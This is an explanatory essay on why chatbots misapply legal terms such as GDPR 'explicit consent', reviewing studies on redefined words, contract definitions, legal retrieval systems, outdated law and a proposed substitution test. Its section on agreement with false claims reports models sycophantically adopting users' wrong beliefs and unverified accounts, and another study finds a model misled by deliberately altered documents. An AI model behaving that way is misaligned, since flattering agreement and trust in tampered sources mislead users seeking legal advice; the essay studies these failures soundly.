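Asking a chatbot the same question again, or asking how sure it is, is little help if the error comes from a familiar word. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 761 questions about the made-up vocabularies with sampling off, so that it always chose the most likely option. It then answered each question ten more times with sampling on. Of the 229 questions it had first got wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 (41%). Wu and Xiao call these errors stable. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 (62%) wrong. That share was 65% for redefined common words and 43% for words with their usual meaning.

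On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were correct. The model's first answer to each was wrong and was the option it rated most likely, so the correct option had a probability of at most 50%. If the model was only choosing between four letters, the chance of drawing the correct one ten times in a row was less than one in a thousand. Something besides the sampling probably differed between the two runs, such as the wording of the prompt or some reasoning before the answer. The share of stable errors is therefore less certain than the count of 93 makes it look.

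Wu and Xiao tested the warning signs by measuring how often each one rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect sign would do so every time, and a coin toss would do so half the time. For redefined common words, the rate was 56% for disagreement among the ten answers and 46% for the model's stated confidence, slightly worse than chance. Stated confidence did better on invented words, at 72%, because it is easier to tell that something is missing when a word is unfamiliar than when it is a common word such as "explicit".

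Checking an answer with a different chatbot isn't reliable either. DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with about 29% expected if the two models' errors were independent. This overlap shows that some questions were hard for both models, but not that context-dependent terms made them hard.

### Missing definitions in contracts

Wu and Xiao's contract questions come from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts. One question is whether the distributor in the "Trademarks" agreement has to report a lookalike name that isn't in Exhibit A. GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when given only the reporting clause, and correctly when also given the definition, which limits the Trademarks to the names in the exhibit.

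Such errors are not rare on questions written to look for them. Wu and Xiao built 6,529 questions from 303 of the contracts and ranked their difficulty by how little probability a small model assigned to the correct answer. GPT-5.6-terra answered 300 questions from each of five difficulty bands. Its error rate ranged from 1.0% in the easiest band to 52.3% in the hardest, and averaged 13.2% when weighted by band size. Because the questions test the edges of definitions, these rates are weak evidence of how often a business would run into the problem with a real contract.

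### What a definition repairs

The results on the made-up vocabularies supported the fourth premise well. The source definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%, and a short explanation that another model drafted from the source raised it to 94.9%. When DeepSeek explained the term from its own knowledge and then used that explanation, its accuracy was only 70.8%.

Wu and Xiao repeated the comparison with glossaries from Reddit communities and with the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. The following table also shows how many correct answers became wrong once the model had the extra text.

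| Questions | Text added | Errors without it | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabularies (761) | Source definition | 229 | 209 | 6 |
| Made-up vocabularies (761) | Model's own explanation | 229 | 86 | 79 |
| Contracts (1,500) | Source definition | 320 | 163 | 83 |
| Reddit glossaries (851) | Source definition | 292 | 243 | 9 |
| Reddit glossaries (851) | Model's own explanation | 292 | 82 | 117 |
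| Exchange documentation (250) | Source definition | 82 | 70 | 3 |
| Exchange documentation (250) | Model's own explanation | 82 | 40 | 23 |

*GPT-5.6-terra answered the contract questions and DeepSeek Flash the others.*

The last column matters because almost any added text changes some answers. On the made-up vocabularies, DeepSeek's own explanations changed 165 of its 761 results, with about as many becoming correct as becoming wrong. Adding a definition may therefore fix an error by chance. The source definitions corrected far more answers on the made-up vocabularies than they made wrong, so chance can't explain much of that gain. In the contracts, they fixed about half of the errors but also made some correct answers wrong. The net improvement was only 80 questions, which raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%.

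Contract definitions often refer to other parts of the document. One question depended on a redacted exhibit, so no definition could have settled it. Wu and Xiao had a model sort the 157 errors that remained. It attributed 53 to the use of a term's usual meaning despite the definition, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links to other terms or clauses, and 15 to definitions that didn't contain enough information. The rest were mostly unlabelled. These labels are a model's guesses, but they suggest that even a correct definition is often not enough to answer the question.

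Results are much better on questions that a definition can settle. On a separate set of 671 contract questions that Wu and Xiao built around definitions, supplying the definitions' original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. Accuracy with a paraphrase was only 90.3%, so the rewording lost some of the contract's meaning.

A repair doesn't prove the model had misread the term, because a definition can also give away the answer. On 456 of the synthetic questions, choosing the option that shared the most words with the drafted explanation gave the right answer 69% of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore looked at 180 questions where word overlap didn't single out an option. On these, the source definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4%.

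Another result suggests that definitions do more than correct misreadings. DeepSeek made 130 errors on the 456 questions, 21 of them about words with their usual meaning. With the drafted explanations, it made 13 errors in total, so at least eight of those 21 must have disappeared, although there was no unusual meaning to correct.

Definitions have helped less where a model already has a strong prior interpretation of the concept. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label online comments as toxic or not, first with only the name of the category and then with definitions, examples or improved prompts. The additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors, and high-confidence errors were the hardest to correct. When given a definition from a different dataset, the models shifted their labels towards it, but their stated confidence did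 not fall. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, and deciding whether a comment is toxic involves more judgement than applying a contract's definition. Still, the fourth premise may not hold outside the setting in which Wu and Xiao tested it.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

Models drafted most of Wu and Xiao's questions and answer keys. Two other models then checked 20 questions from each collection against the source. Both supported the answer key on 18 of the synthetic questions and 13 of the contract questions, but on only 3 of the Reddit questions and 5 of those from the exchange documentation. In most of the remaining cases, at least one model rated the source insufficient or ambiguous, which doesn't make the key wrong. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange documentation collections as exploratory for this reason.

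One of them also reviewed 27 questions by hand and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. In one, the four options were only the letters A to D. Another treated a step as compulsory when the contract only allowed it. The sample deliberately included many questions on which the checking models had disagreed, so the result doesn't imply that half of all the questions are faulty. Removing the 14 barely changed how well the small model ranked questions by difficulty, but no human has reviewed most of the other answer keys.

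Random mistakes in the answer keys would raise the error rate for all three kinds of word, so they can't easily explain the order in the synthetic results. They are a bigger problem for the contract figures, where a wrong key can make a sound answer look like an error and a correct repair look like harm. The multiple-choice format is another limit, because users don't supply four options and the models couldn't ask what a term meant or look it up.

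### Definitions that contradict what a model has learned

Wu and Xiao mostly tested what happens when a definition is missing. In earlier experiments, researchers put a new definition in the prompt and checked whether the model used it, which tests how strongly the usual meaning persists despite the new one.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry consisted of 1,244 redefinitions. A typical item redefines π as 462 and asks whether its first digit is 4 or 3. Everyone who checked a sample of the items agreed with the answers. But in every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the families ended at or below chance.

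Wu and Xiao ran the same 1,244 items on current models. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. The items have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, the best models now rarely fail to apply a simple definition they are given.

Models revert to a term's old meaning more often when questions are harder. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models new values for 15 constants, including π and the speed of light. The hardest version replaced a constant with another of a very different size and asked a question that took several steps to answer. The largest Llama 3 model used the old value on eight of the 15 questions, the middle-sized model on five, and the smallest on three. On questions that needed only simple arithmetic,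 the largest model did so once.

One of the hard questions is to calculate the Earth's surface area after π has been redefined, but its wording doesn't mention π. The model has to recognize that the new value applies, much as a chatbot answering a question about an eviction has to recognize that the answer depends on who counts as a tenant. The questions are artificial, and because there are only 15 constants, each answer changes the rate by almost seven percentage points.

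The multiple-choice format increased errors in this experiment. When the old answer was among the options, the largest Llama model chose it on 14 of the 15 hard questions. Wu and Xiao's questions were also multiple choice, so the error rates they report may overstate how often a model would use the usual meaning when writing its own answer.

A small test of more recent models supports the same conclusion. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro seven questions that redefined symbols and components from digital logic. Two of the models got six right and the third got five. In one question, the prompt said that writing two letters together, as in AB, meant "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B". ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression using the usual meaning. Seven questions are too few to establish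 an error rate, but the mistakes show that the problem still occurs in these models.

### From contracts to the GDPR

The contract in the Trademarks example defines the word for its own purposes, so the definition is available only to a model that has been given the contract. The GDPR's definition of consent, by contrast, is on the EU's website and many pages about privacy, so it was very probably in the training text of every major model. If a chatbot still confuses "explicit" with "unambiguous", it may have learned the correct meaning and failed to apply it.

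A definition is missing if the model has neither learned it nor been given it, and unselected if the model has learned it but answers from another meaning. Either problem can cause the same wrong answer. Asking the model to explain the term first can't supply a missing definition, and Wu and Xiao's results on the made-up vocabularies support this. It could well help with an unselected one, because the explanation puts the legal meaning into the text from which the model continues.

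Nobody seems to have run this comparison on the GDPR, but two of Wu and Xiao's collections come from public sources that a model could have seen in training. On the exchange documentation, the model's own explanations raised accuracy from 67.2% to 74.0%, so it may have known some of the definitions without using them. On the Reddit glossaries, the explanations lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 61.6%. Many answer keys in both collections are doubtful, so these results are weak evidence at best.

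On the Reddit questions, GPT-6-astra got 14.8% of those about glossary terms wrong and 14.3% of those about ordinary words from the same communities, which is practically no difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 34.3% and 23.5% wrong. The stronger model may have learned the communities' meanings or been better at inferring them from the comments. Either way, publicly available special meanings caused it few extra errors. The GDPR is far better documented than any Reddit glossary, so one would expect its terms to cause a leading model even fewer.

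A model can leave out a legal rule that it has learned. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of the engineering association IEEE and asked whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under the GDPR. The answer began with "Yes" and mentioned none of the exceptions. After Dewri added the sentence "Provide a comprehensive answer", the model wrote that the right isn't absolute and listed several exceptions, including legal obligations. The added sentence contained no information about the law, so the model must already have learned the exceptions. This is a single example from an older model, and it concerns a missing exception, not a misread word.

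Dewri also warns that a model without GDPR context might take "data controller" to mean the person who owns the data, when it means the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. That would be a clear case of the fallback in the third premise, but the article does not measure how often it happens.

A model's recall of a rule can be tested separately from its ability to identify when the rule applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) does this for Chinese civil law, where a new code replaced several older statutes. One set of questions tests the content of each version, and another tests when each version applies. Under the old Succession Law, for instance, only the descendants of a child who had died could inherit in that child's place, while the Civil Code also lets the children of a brother or sister who had died inherit in their parent's place. A model could state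 both rules correctly and still apply the wrong one to a death in 2015. The same approach would work for consent, with one set of questions about what "explicit" and "unambiguous" require and another about which standard governs a given use of data.

Unlike the Trademarks clause, consent is described inconsistently in public text. Dewri's own article on how models misread privacy documents describes the GDPR as requiring "explicit permission before data collection", which blurs the same two standards. A model trained on such text may have learned both the correct meaning and a loose one. If it chose the loose one, the error would come from writing about privacy, rather than from a return to everyday English as the third premise supposes.

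The GDPR's definitions would only partly help. Article 4(11) requires consent to be unambiguous, which casts doubt on the claim that it must always be explicit. But the GDPR never defines "explicit", so a model would need guidance or court decisions to determine what an express statement involves. In that respect the term resembles the contract definitions that refer to an exhibit.

A model could also understand both words and still agree with the false claim. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, altered technical definitions and asked models to spot the faulty ones. Every model missed the same 69, of which 62 had lost a piece of information. For example, one correct definition described a system in which "the interaction between the user and the system" resembles a human dialogue. The faulty version left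 out the user and the system, and every model accepted it. In 78 other cases, both models that reason before answering accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The team attributes this to broad knowledge, which lets a model fill in what a definition leaves out and so hides the omission.

"Consent must be explicit" is also missing a condition. With "for sensitive data" added, it would be roughly true, at least where a business relies on consent. A model with good legal knowledge might fill in the condition and agree, when it should have pointed out that the condition was missing.

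## Other explanations for the same errors

A chatbot may say that all consent under the GDPR must be explicit for reasons other than misinterpreting the word "explicit". It may tend to agree with users, or it may be repeating a mistake that is common on the web, recalling an old draft or another country's law, assuming a fact the user left out, or reacting to the wording of the question. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

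### Agreement with false claims

All 122 claims in the Purdue study were false, so every "yes" counted as an error. Two chatbots that each agree with 40 out of 100 false claims about the law would get the same error rate on this test, even if one knew much more law than the other. One might also agree with 40 out of 100 true claims, which would mean it can't tell true from false. The other might agree with 95 of the true claims, which would mean it knows a good deal of law but says yes too readily.

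Testing models only on real cases can make them look more accurate than they are. Dahl and colleagues found that models did best when asked whether a court case existed, partly because they tended to say yes about any case. The same tendency led to wrong answers when a question rested on a false legal assumption, such as one asking when the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it has never overruled.

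Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with a user's view when it would otherwise have answered differently. They distinguish this from ignorance by asking the same question with and without the user's mistaken belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes such a test of three models. All three sometimes gave the user's wrong answer, even to questions they had answered correctly without seeing the user's belief, and ignorance can't explain those changes. The models also moved from uncertainty to the user's wrong answer, more often when they reasoned before answering.

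How a model is trained can make these errors more common. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warmer had error rates 6.8 percentage points higher than the original versions on plain questions, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

The Purdue team didn't tell the chatbots that the user believed the claim, so its questions probably put less pressure on them than many real users do. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about personal choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 points on average. Many newer models agreed less when the question ended in "right?", but nearly all of them agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Such choices have no correct answer, so the effects may be larger or smaller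 for statements of law.

A model's agreement with the user can be harder to spot in a legal consultation. According to *DLawBench* (2026), a model may accept a client's unverified account of a dispute and then use its legal knowledge to support it. The advice can then be wrong even if the model states the law accurately.

The Purdue study used the same question and only false claims in all six categories, so a general tendency to agree should have raised the error rate in every category. It doesn't explain why law had the highest rate. To explain that, the tendency would have to be stronger for law, perhaps because the chatbots were less sure of the answers and so agreed more readily. In that case, a lack of legal knowledge would be part of the cause.

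Agreement is also hard to score. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often mix corrections of false statements with affirmative phrasing and hedges. Some of the Purdue answers did this, opening with "Yes, it is true" and then refuting the claim. A single label for the whole answer hides this mixture.

### False premises in systems that search the law

A system that retrieves legal text before answering should be better able to reject a false claim. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight such systems in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They paired each of four models with two search methods: BM25, which looks for passages that share words with the question, and E5, which looks for passages with a similar meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about a national civil code.

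Das and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if at least one of its claims lacked support. By that measure, hallucination rates ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%.

| Search method and model | GDPR: answers | GDPR: claims | Civil code: answers | Civil code: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 2.9% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 3.4% | 41.1% | 16.4% |
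| BM25, Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 4.6% | 45.8% | 17.9% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.6% | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 4.7% |
| E5, Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 32.1% | 11.2% |

*Share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, and share of claims that were hallucinated.*

With BM25 retrieval, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. Very few of these claims lacked support, but a fifth of the answers contained at least one that did. Across the eight systems, most answers with unsupported claims had only one.

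A claim can lack support and still be true, so these figures don't show how often the systems got the law wrong. Das and colleagues therefore also give a strict rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. By their definitions, the strict rate can't be higher than the ordinary one, yet for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%. The two rates must come from different comparisons, so a low figure in the table doesn't guarantee that few answers were wrong.

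Some of the questions contained a false premise. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. Only 13 of the 317 questions had a false premise, so the team also used 142 questions that a legal expert had written for the study. At least 57 of those had a false premise. Six of the eight systems answered the 142 questions.

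| Search method and model | GDPR, benchmark (8 questions) | GDPR, expert-written (26) | Civil code, benchmark (5) | Civil code, expert-written (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 0% | 30.8% | 0% | 32.3% |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 25.0% | 23.1% | 40.0% | 9.7% |
| BM25, Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 53.9% | 80.0% | 41.9% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 12.5% | 23.1% | 20.0% | 38.7% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
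| E5, Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 30.8% | 60.0% | 54.8% |

*Share of answers to false-premise questions with at least one hallucinated claim.*

GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on the 13 benchmark questions, but its error rate on the expert's questions was above 30%. A system with a 30% chance of error per question would get 13 in a row right only about 1% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the expert's questions were probably harder.

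The expert's questions also provide the better evidence that false premises lead to errors. Averaged over the six systems, the error rate on the GDPR was 29% for questions with a false premise and 19% for general questions. On the civil code, the rates were 31% and 19%. The benchmark's GDPR questions showed the reverse, with error rates of 20% for false premises and 29% for general questions, but eight questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

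Even so, an answer to one of these questions can be marked as hallucinated without accepting the false premise. An answer that rejects the public registry but adds an unsupported detail about another duty gets the same mark as one that invents a procedure for using the registry. This matters most for GPT-5, which contradicted the evidence less often than GPT-4 on the expert's questions but made more unsupported statements. GPT-5's true rate of accepting false premises could be well below 30%.

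### Mistakes that many web pages share

If people often write down a mistake, a language model learns it as a likely answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans called such answers "imitative falsehoods" in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are long obsolete, but the idea that a model can give a wrong answer because it has learned its training text well is still useful.

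The claim about explicit consent is a good candidate for an imitative falsehood. Usercentrics' *European Data Protection Board guidelines for consent*, an undated summary by a company that sells consent software, says that valid consent must be "voluntary, explicit and granular". In the guidelines themselves, the Board treats explicit consent as a separate, stricter standard. The summary appears to mean only that people must do something to agree, because it later uses "explicitly" to rule out scrolling as a form of consent. A web designer could probably follow this advice without harm, but a model trained on many similar pages would learn to associate "explicit" with "GDPR consent".

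News reports about the 2012 draft, which did require explicit consent in all cases, could have had the same effect. Articles that correct the mistake, such as Lee and Pickering's list of myths, could have too, since they have to state it first.

Learning from the same web pages could explain why ChatGPT kept getting the same Purdue claims wrong and why different models chose the same wrong options on Colombian law. But the models would also make these errors if some questions were simply hard, so the findings only weakly support this explanation.

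The Purdue source check also offers little support for imitation as the cause, since only about a tenth of the linked pages that the team read contained false information. But a model learns from far more pages than it links to. A larger problem for this explanation is that the correct wording is also common on the web. Imitation could cause the errors only if the loose wording were common enough for models to learn it instead, and nobody seems to have counted how often each appears.

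Imitation is also hard to separate from confusion about the term. The person who wrote the web page may have confused "explicit" with "unambiguous", and the model may be copying that mistake. An unfamiliar case would help to tell the two apart. For example, the model could be asked whether a client who fills in the Dublin coach's health questionnaire, which has no statement of consent, has given explicit consent. A model that takes "explicit" to mean "clear" would probably answer yes, which is wrong, while one that merely repeats a stock sentence about the GDPR might well answer correctly.

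### Outdated and foreign law

A model can also state a rule that is correct for another date or another country. Turkey's data protection law, for example, requires "explicit consent" for any use of personal data unless a listed exception applies. It defines the term as freely given, specific and informed consent, which is similar to the GDPR's wording for ordinary consent. A model that blended the two laws would answer that consent under the GDPR must be explicit.

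A model that learned a law before it was amended can make an error that looks like confusion between two legal terms. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, because the Civil Code required "written form", which means a signed document. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", which includes email. A chatbot that gives the landlord's answer may distinguish the two terms correctly but have learned the old version of the law.

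Prior and colleagues wrote 312 questions of this kind with the help of a model, and experts validated them. Models that answered from memory did much worse when the law had changed after their training cut-off. Web search helped unreliably and also led models to apply new rules to old events. In one of the test questions, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that August allowed it, so a model that looks up today's text will get the answer wrong.

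Other tests suggest that models have a weak grasp of which version of a law applies. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered about 60% of the 452 questions correctly, and reasoning before answering made almost no difference. The most common errors concerned only the tag that identifies a version, which GPT-5.4 often left out, so its score may understate its knowledge. When the question named a version and asked whether it was in force on a certain date, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 67% to 91%.

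*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for EU law. It uses 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its application. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 29.5% of them wrong from memory, but only 2.5% wrong when it had both documents. When the documents contained misleading changes, such as altered dates, it got 86% wrong, even though its instructions allowed it to disregard text that seemed misleading. It also got 81% wrong with altered medical texts, so relying on a false source isn't specific to law.

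Even a retrieved document that no one has tampered with can mislead a model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents led models to give up correct answers they had produced from memory.

Outdated law is a poor explanation for the error about consent. The GDPR's definition hasn't changed since 2016, years before ChatGPT and Bard existed, so only text about the draft or the earlier debate could have misled them. The claim also names the GDPR, which should make a model less likely to draw on other countries' laws. The models could still have confused jurisdictions, but Molfetta and colleagues call this problem underexplored, and nobody seems to have tested whether it affects answers about consent.

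### Missing facts and everyday wording

When a user asks "Does consent have to be explicit?" without saying what data are involved, the chatbot has to guess. If it assumes the question is about health data, "yes" is a reasonable answer.

Lou and Shin argue that this kind of gap is typical of people without lawyers, who leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. They cite research in which models silently filled in a missing detail and answered 41.1% of the time. They also cite evidence that training models to reason makes them less likely to withhold an answer when they should.

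Lou and Shin's own experiment tests something narrower. They either added typing errors to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams or surrounded the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate. But Lou and Shin didn't remove facts from the questions or add popular myths about the law, so the result shows only that typing errors and irrelevant text can make small models less accurate.

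A chatbot might also get the law right but take the user's words in their everyday sense. Someone who has never read the GDPR and asks whether consent must be "explicit" may want to know whether a company needs their actual agreement or can treat silence as a yes. If so, the best short answer is "yes, you have to agree actively". The Purdue team wrote its questions to sound like an ordinary user's but marked the answers by the legal meaning of the words, so some of the answers it counted as errors could have been sensible replies to what an ordinary person would have meant.

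The model may be able to identify the legal meaning of "explicit" but use the everyday meaning because it infers that the user doesn't know the legal one. The Purdue team attributes the same reading to the model missing the legal meaning. If the model is instead adapting to the user, the chatbot would give a different answer to someone who introduced themselves as a data protection lawyer.

There is little sign that everyday wording raises error rates in general. Das and colleagues sorted their benchmark questions by who would be likely to ask them. On the GDPR, seven of the eight systems had lower error rates on the 20 citizen questions than on the legal expert questions. On the civil code, the result depended on the system. Llama with BM25 hallucinated in its answers to 80% of the citizen questions and 26% of the expert questions, perhaps because BM25 finds little when a person's words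 differ from the code's. With E5, which searches by meaning, Llama's rate on the citizen questions was 23%. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated on 3% of the citizen questions and 12% of the expert questions.

The citizens' questions are also much tidier than what real people type. For example, one short, specific and complete question asks for the minimum age at which a child's consent is valid under the GDPR. The Purdue claims were just as tidy, so buried facts and rambling stories can't explain the error rate on those claims.

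### Changes of phrasing

A model's answer can also change with the form of the question, even if the meaning stays the same. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this with questions about the ordinary meaning of words in insurance policies. In one scenario, a policy covers damage to a car's "accessories", and an accident breaks a GPS device in the car. The question is whether an ordinary English speaker would say that the policy covers the device.

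The researchers put 138 scenarios to 15 models and asked each question in nine ways. Some changes were slight, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or with its negation. If a model's judgement depended only on the scenario, it would be the same in all nine answers. The judgement was the same in all nine for 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

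That figure overstates how erratic the models were, because a single odd answer out of nine was enough to break the agreement. One of the formats also asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, a double negative that confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same judgement in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 scenarios. But when Llama 70B had to agree or disagree that the person was "not covered" instead of "covered", the share of scenarios in which it found coverage moved by 44 percentage points. Three other models gave the same answer to every scenario in the plain yes-or-no format, so they were probably not responding to the facts.

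*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that very subtle, possibly unintentional changes in a judge's question can reverse a commercial chatbot's answer. It advises judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal text means.

By contrast, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that the answers of different model families converge even when the settings and prompts vary, and that people disagree with one another more than the models do. The choice of models may explain part of this conflict. Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little training beyond next-word prediction and following instructions, to test whether training on a huge amount of text is enough. They also mention a follow-up study in which GPT-5's judgements were fairly stable when it reasoned before answering, but still didn't match people's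 closely. Phrasing therefore probably matters less for today's leading models than it did for ChatGPT and Bard in 2023.

In the Purdue study, rewording a question led to errors on more claims than repeating it did, so phrasing clearly affected the results. But sensitivity to phrasing should turn some wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse. It could explain a higher error rate in law only if the chatbots' chances of answering right or wrong were closer to equal on the legal claims, so that a small change of wording could change the answer.

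### What each explanation predicts

One wrong answer about consent fits nearly all of these explanations, but they predict different results if the question changes. The starting point is the false claim "Under the GDPR, consent must be explicit". Someone could make one of three changes to it:

- **The term:** replace "explicit" with its legal meaning, so that the claim becomes "consent must be given in an express statement". This is still false.
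- **The truth of the claim:** ask about "Under the GDPR, consent can be valid without being explicit", which is true.
- **The framing:** drop the claim and ask "What standard of consent does the GDPR set for ordinary personal data?"

The true claim helps distinguish a model that simply agrees, which will get it right, from one that takes "explicit" to mean "clear", which will reject it. Misreading the term and repeating a common mistake lead to similar predictions, so telling them apart would require an unfamiliar case such as the coach's questionnaire. Each prediction assumes that its explanation is the only cause.

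| Explanation | Spell out the term | Make the claim true | Ask an open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads "explicit" | Fewer errors | Wrongly rejects the claim | Uses "explicit" and "unambiguous" interchangeably |
| The model tends to agree | No change | Correctly accepts the claim | Far fewer errors |
| The model repeats a common mistake | Fewer errors, because the sentence is less familiar | Wrongly rejects the claim | Still answers "explicit" |
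| The model applies an old draft or foreign law | Errors only if that law also demands a statement | Wrongly rejects the claim | Still gives the other law's standard |
| The model assumes that the data are sensitive | No change | Wrongly rejects the claim | Correct, because the question says the data are ordinary |
| The model takes the user's words in their everyday sense | Fewer errors | Wrongly rejects the claim, unless the user seems to be a lawyer | Correct |
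| The model is sensitive to phrasing | Changes in either direction, as with any rewording | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |

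## How to measure the effect of a legal term

Chen and colleagues proposed testing their explanation by repeating their experiments after "substituting legal language in these misconceptions with plain language". Fewer errors would then mean that the legal language was part of the cause. The idea is sound, but replacing a legal term with its everyday equivalent can change whether a claim is true, as it does in their own example. Replacing "explicit" with "clear" turns the false claim "Under the GDPR, consent must be explicit" into "Under the GDPR, consent must be clear", which is true because even ordinary consent has to be unambiguous. A chatbot that said yes to both versions would appear to improve only because the correct answer had changed.

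The replacement therefore has to keep the legal meaning, which an everyday synonym often doesn't. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Quebec, where "automobile" and "vehicle" mean much the same in conversation. In law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle can also move by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Swapping the words in an insurance policy could change what it covers.

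In a substitution test, researchers ask the model each question twice, once with the legal term and once with its legal meaning spelled out, and compare the error rates. For "explicit consent", the spelled-out version can be "a statement of consent that the person writes, says or ticks". This wording describes explicit consent without revealing when the law requires it, so it doesn't give away the answer.

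### Eight claims about consent

Each test claim should name the type of data so that a chatbot doesn't have to guess it. Every claim can begin "Under the GDPR, when a business relies on consent to use ...", followed by either "email addresses for a gardening newsletter" or "health data".

| Data | With the term | With the meaning spelled out | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | the consent must be explicit | people must write, say or tick a statement of consent | False |
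| Newsletter | the consent can be valid without being explicit | the consent can be valid even if people never write, say or tick a statement of consent | True |
| Health data | the consent must be explicit | people must write, say or tick a statement of consent | True |
| Health data | the consent can be valid without being explicit | the consent can be valid even if people never write, say or tick a statement of consent | False |

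Suppose a model interprets "explicit" as "clear". It will answer that consent must be explicit for both kinds of data, which is wrong for the newsletter and right for health data. Once the claims spell out the meaning, it should get all four right. Another model might interpret "explicit consent" correctly but apply the GDPR's requirement for it to all personal data. It will give the same answers as the first model when the claims contain the term, but it will still be wrong about the newsletter when the claims spell out the meaning. The test can therefore distinguish errors about the term from errors about the rule, which the Purdue labels couldn't do.

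Changing the words can't show whether an error came from a misread word or a memorised sentence, because the change may disrupt both. Telling them apart requires an unfamiliar case, such as the Dublin coach's questionnaire.

The true claim about the newsletter includes "without being explicit" to distinguish a model that treats "unambiguous" and "explicit" as synonyms from one that agrees with everything. The first model would reject the claim, and the second would accept it. Both would accept the simpler claim "unambiguous consent is enough", as well as "the consent must be explicit". The negative wording may itself cause some errors, but it appears in one true claim and one false one, so those errors should be visible in the results for both kinds of data.

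Rewording alone can also change an answer, as it did in the Purdue study, so each claim needs a third version. This version keeps the term but changes the other words, and is about as long as the spelled-out version. An example is "the business has to make sure that the consent it gets from each person is explicit". The effect of the term is the error rate on these reworded claims minus the error rate on the spelled-out ones.

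A real test would need many terms besides consent. For example, an item on robbery in English law could pair the false claim "Someone who takes a bag from an empty car commits robbery" with the reworded version "Someone who takes a bag from an empty car commits the crime of stealing by force or threat". A lawyer should check that both claims in each pair have the same legal meaning.

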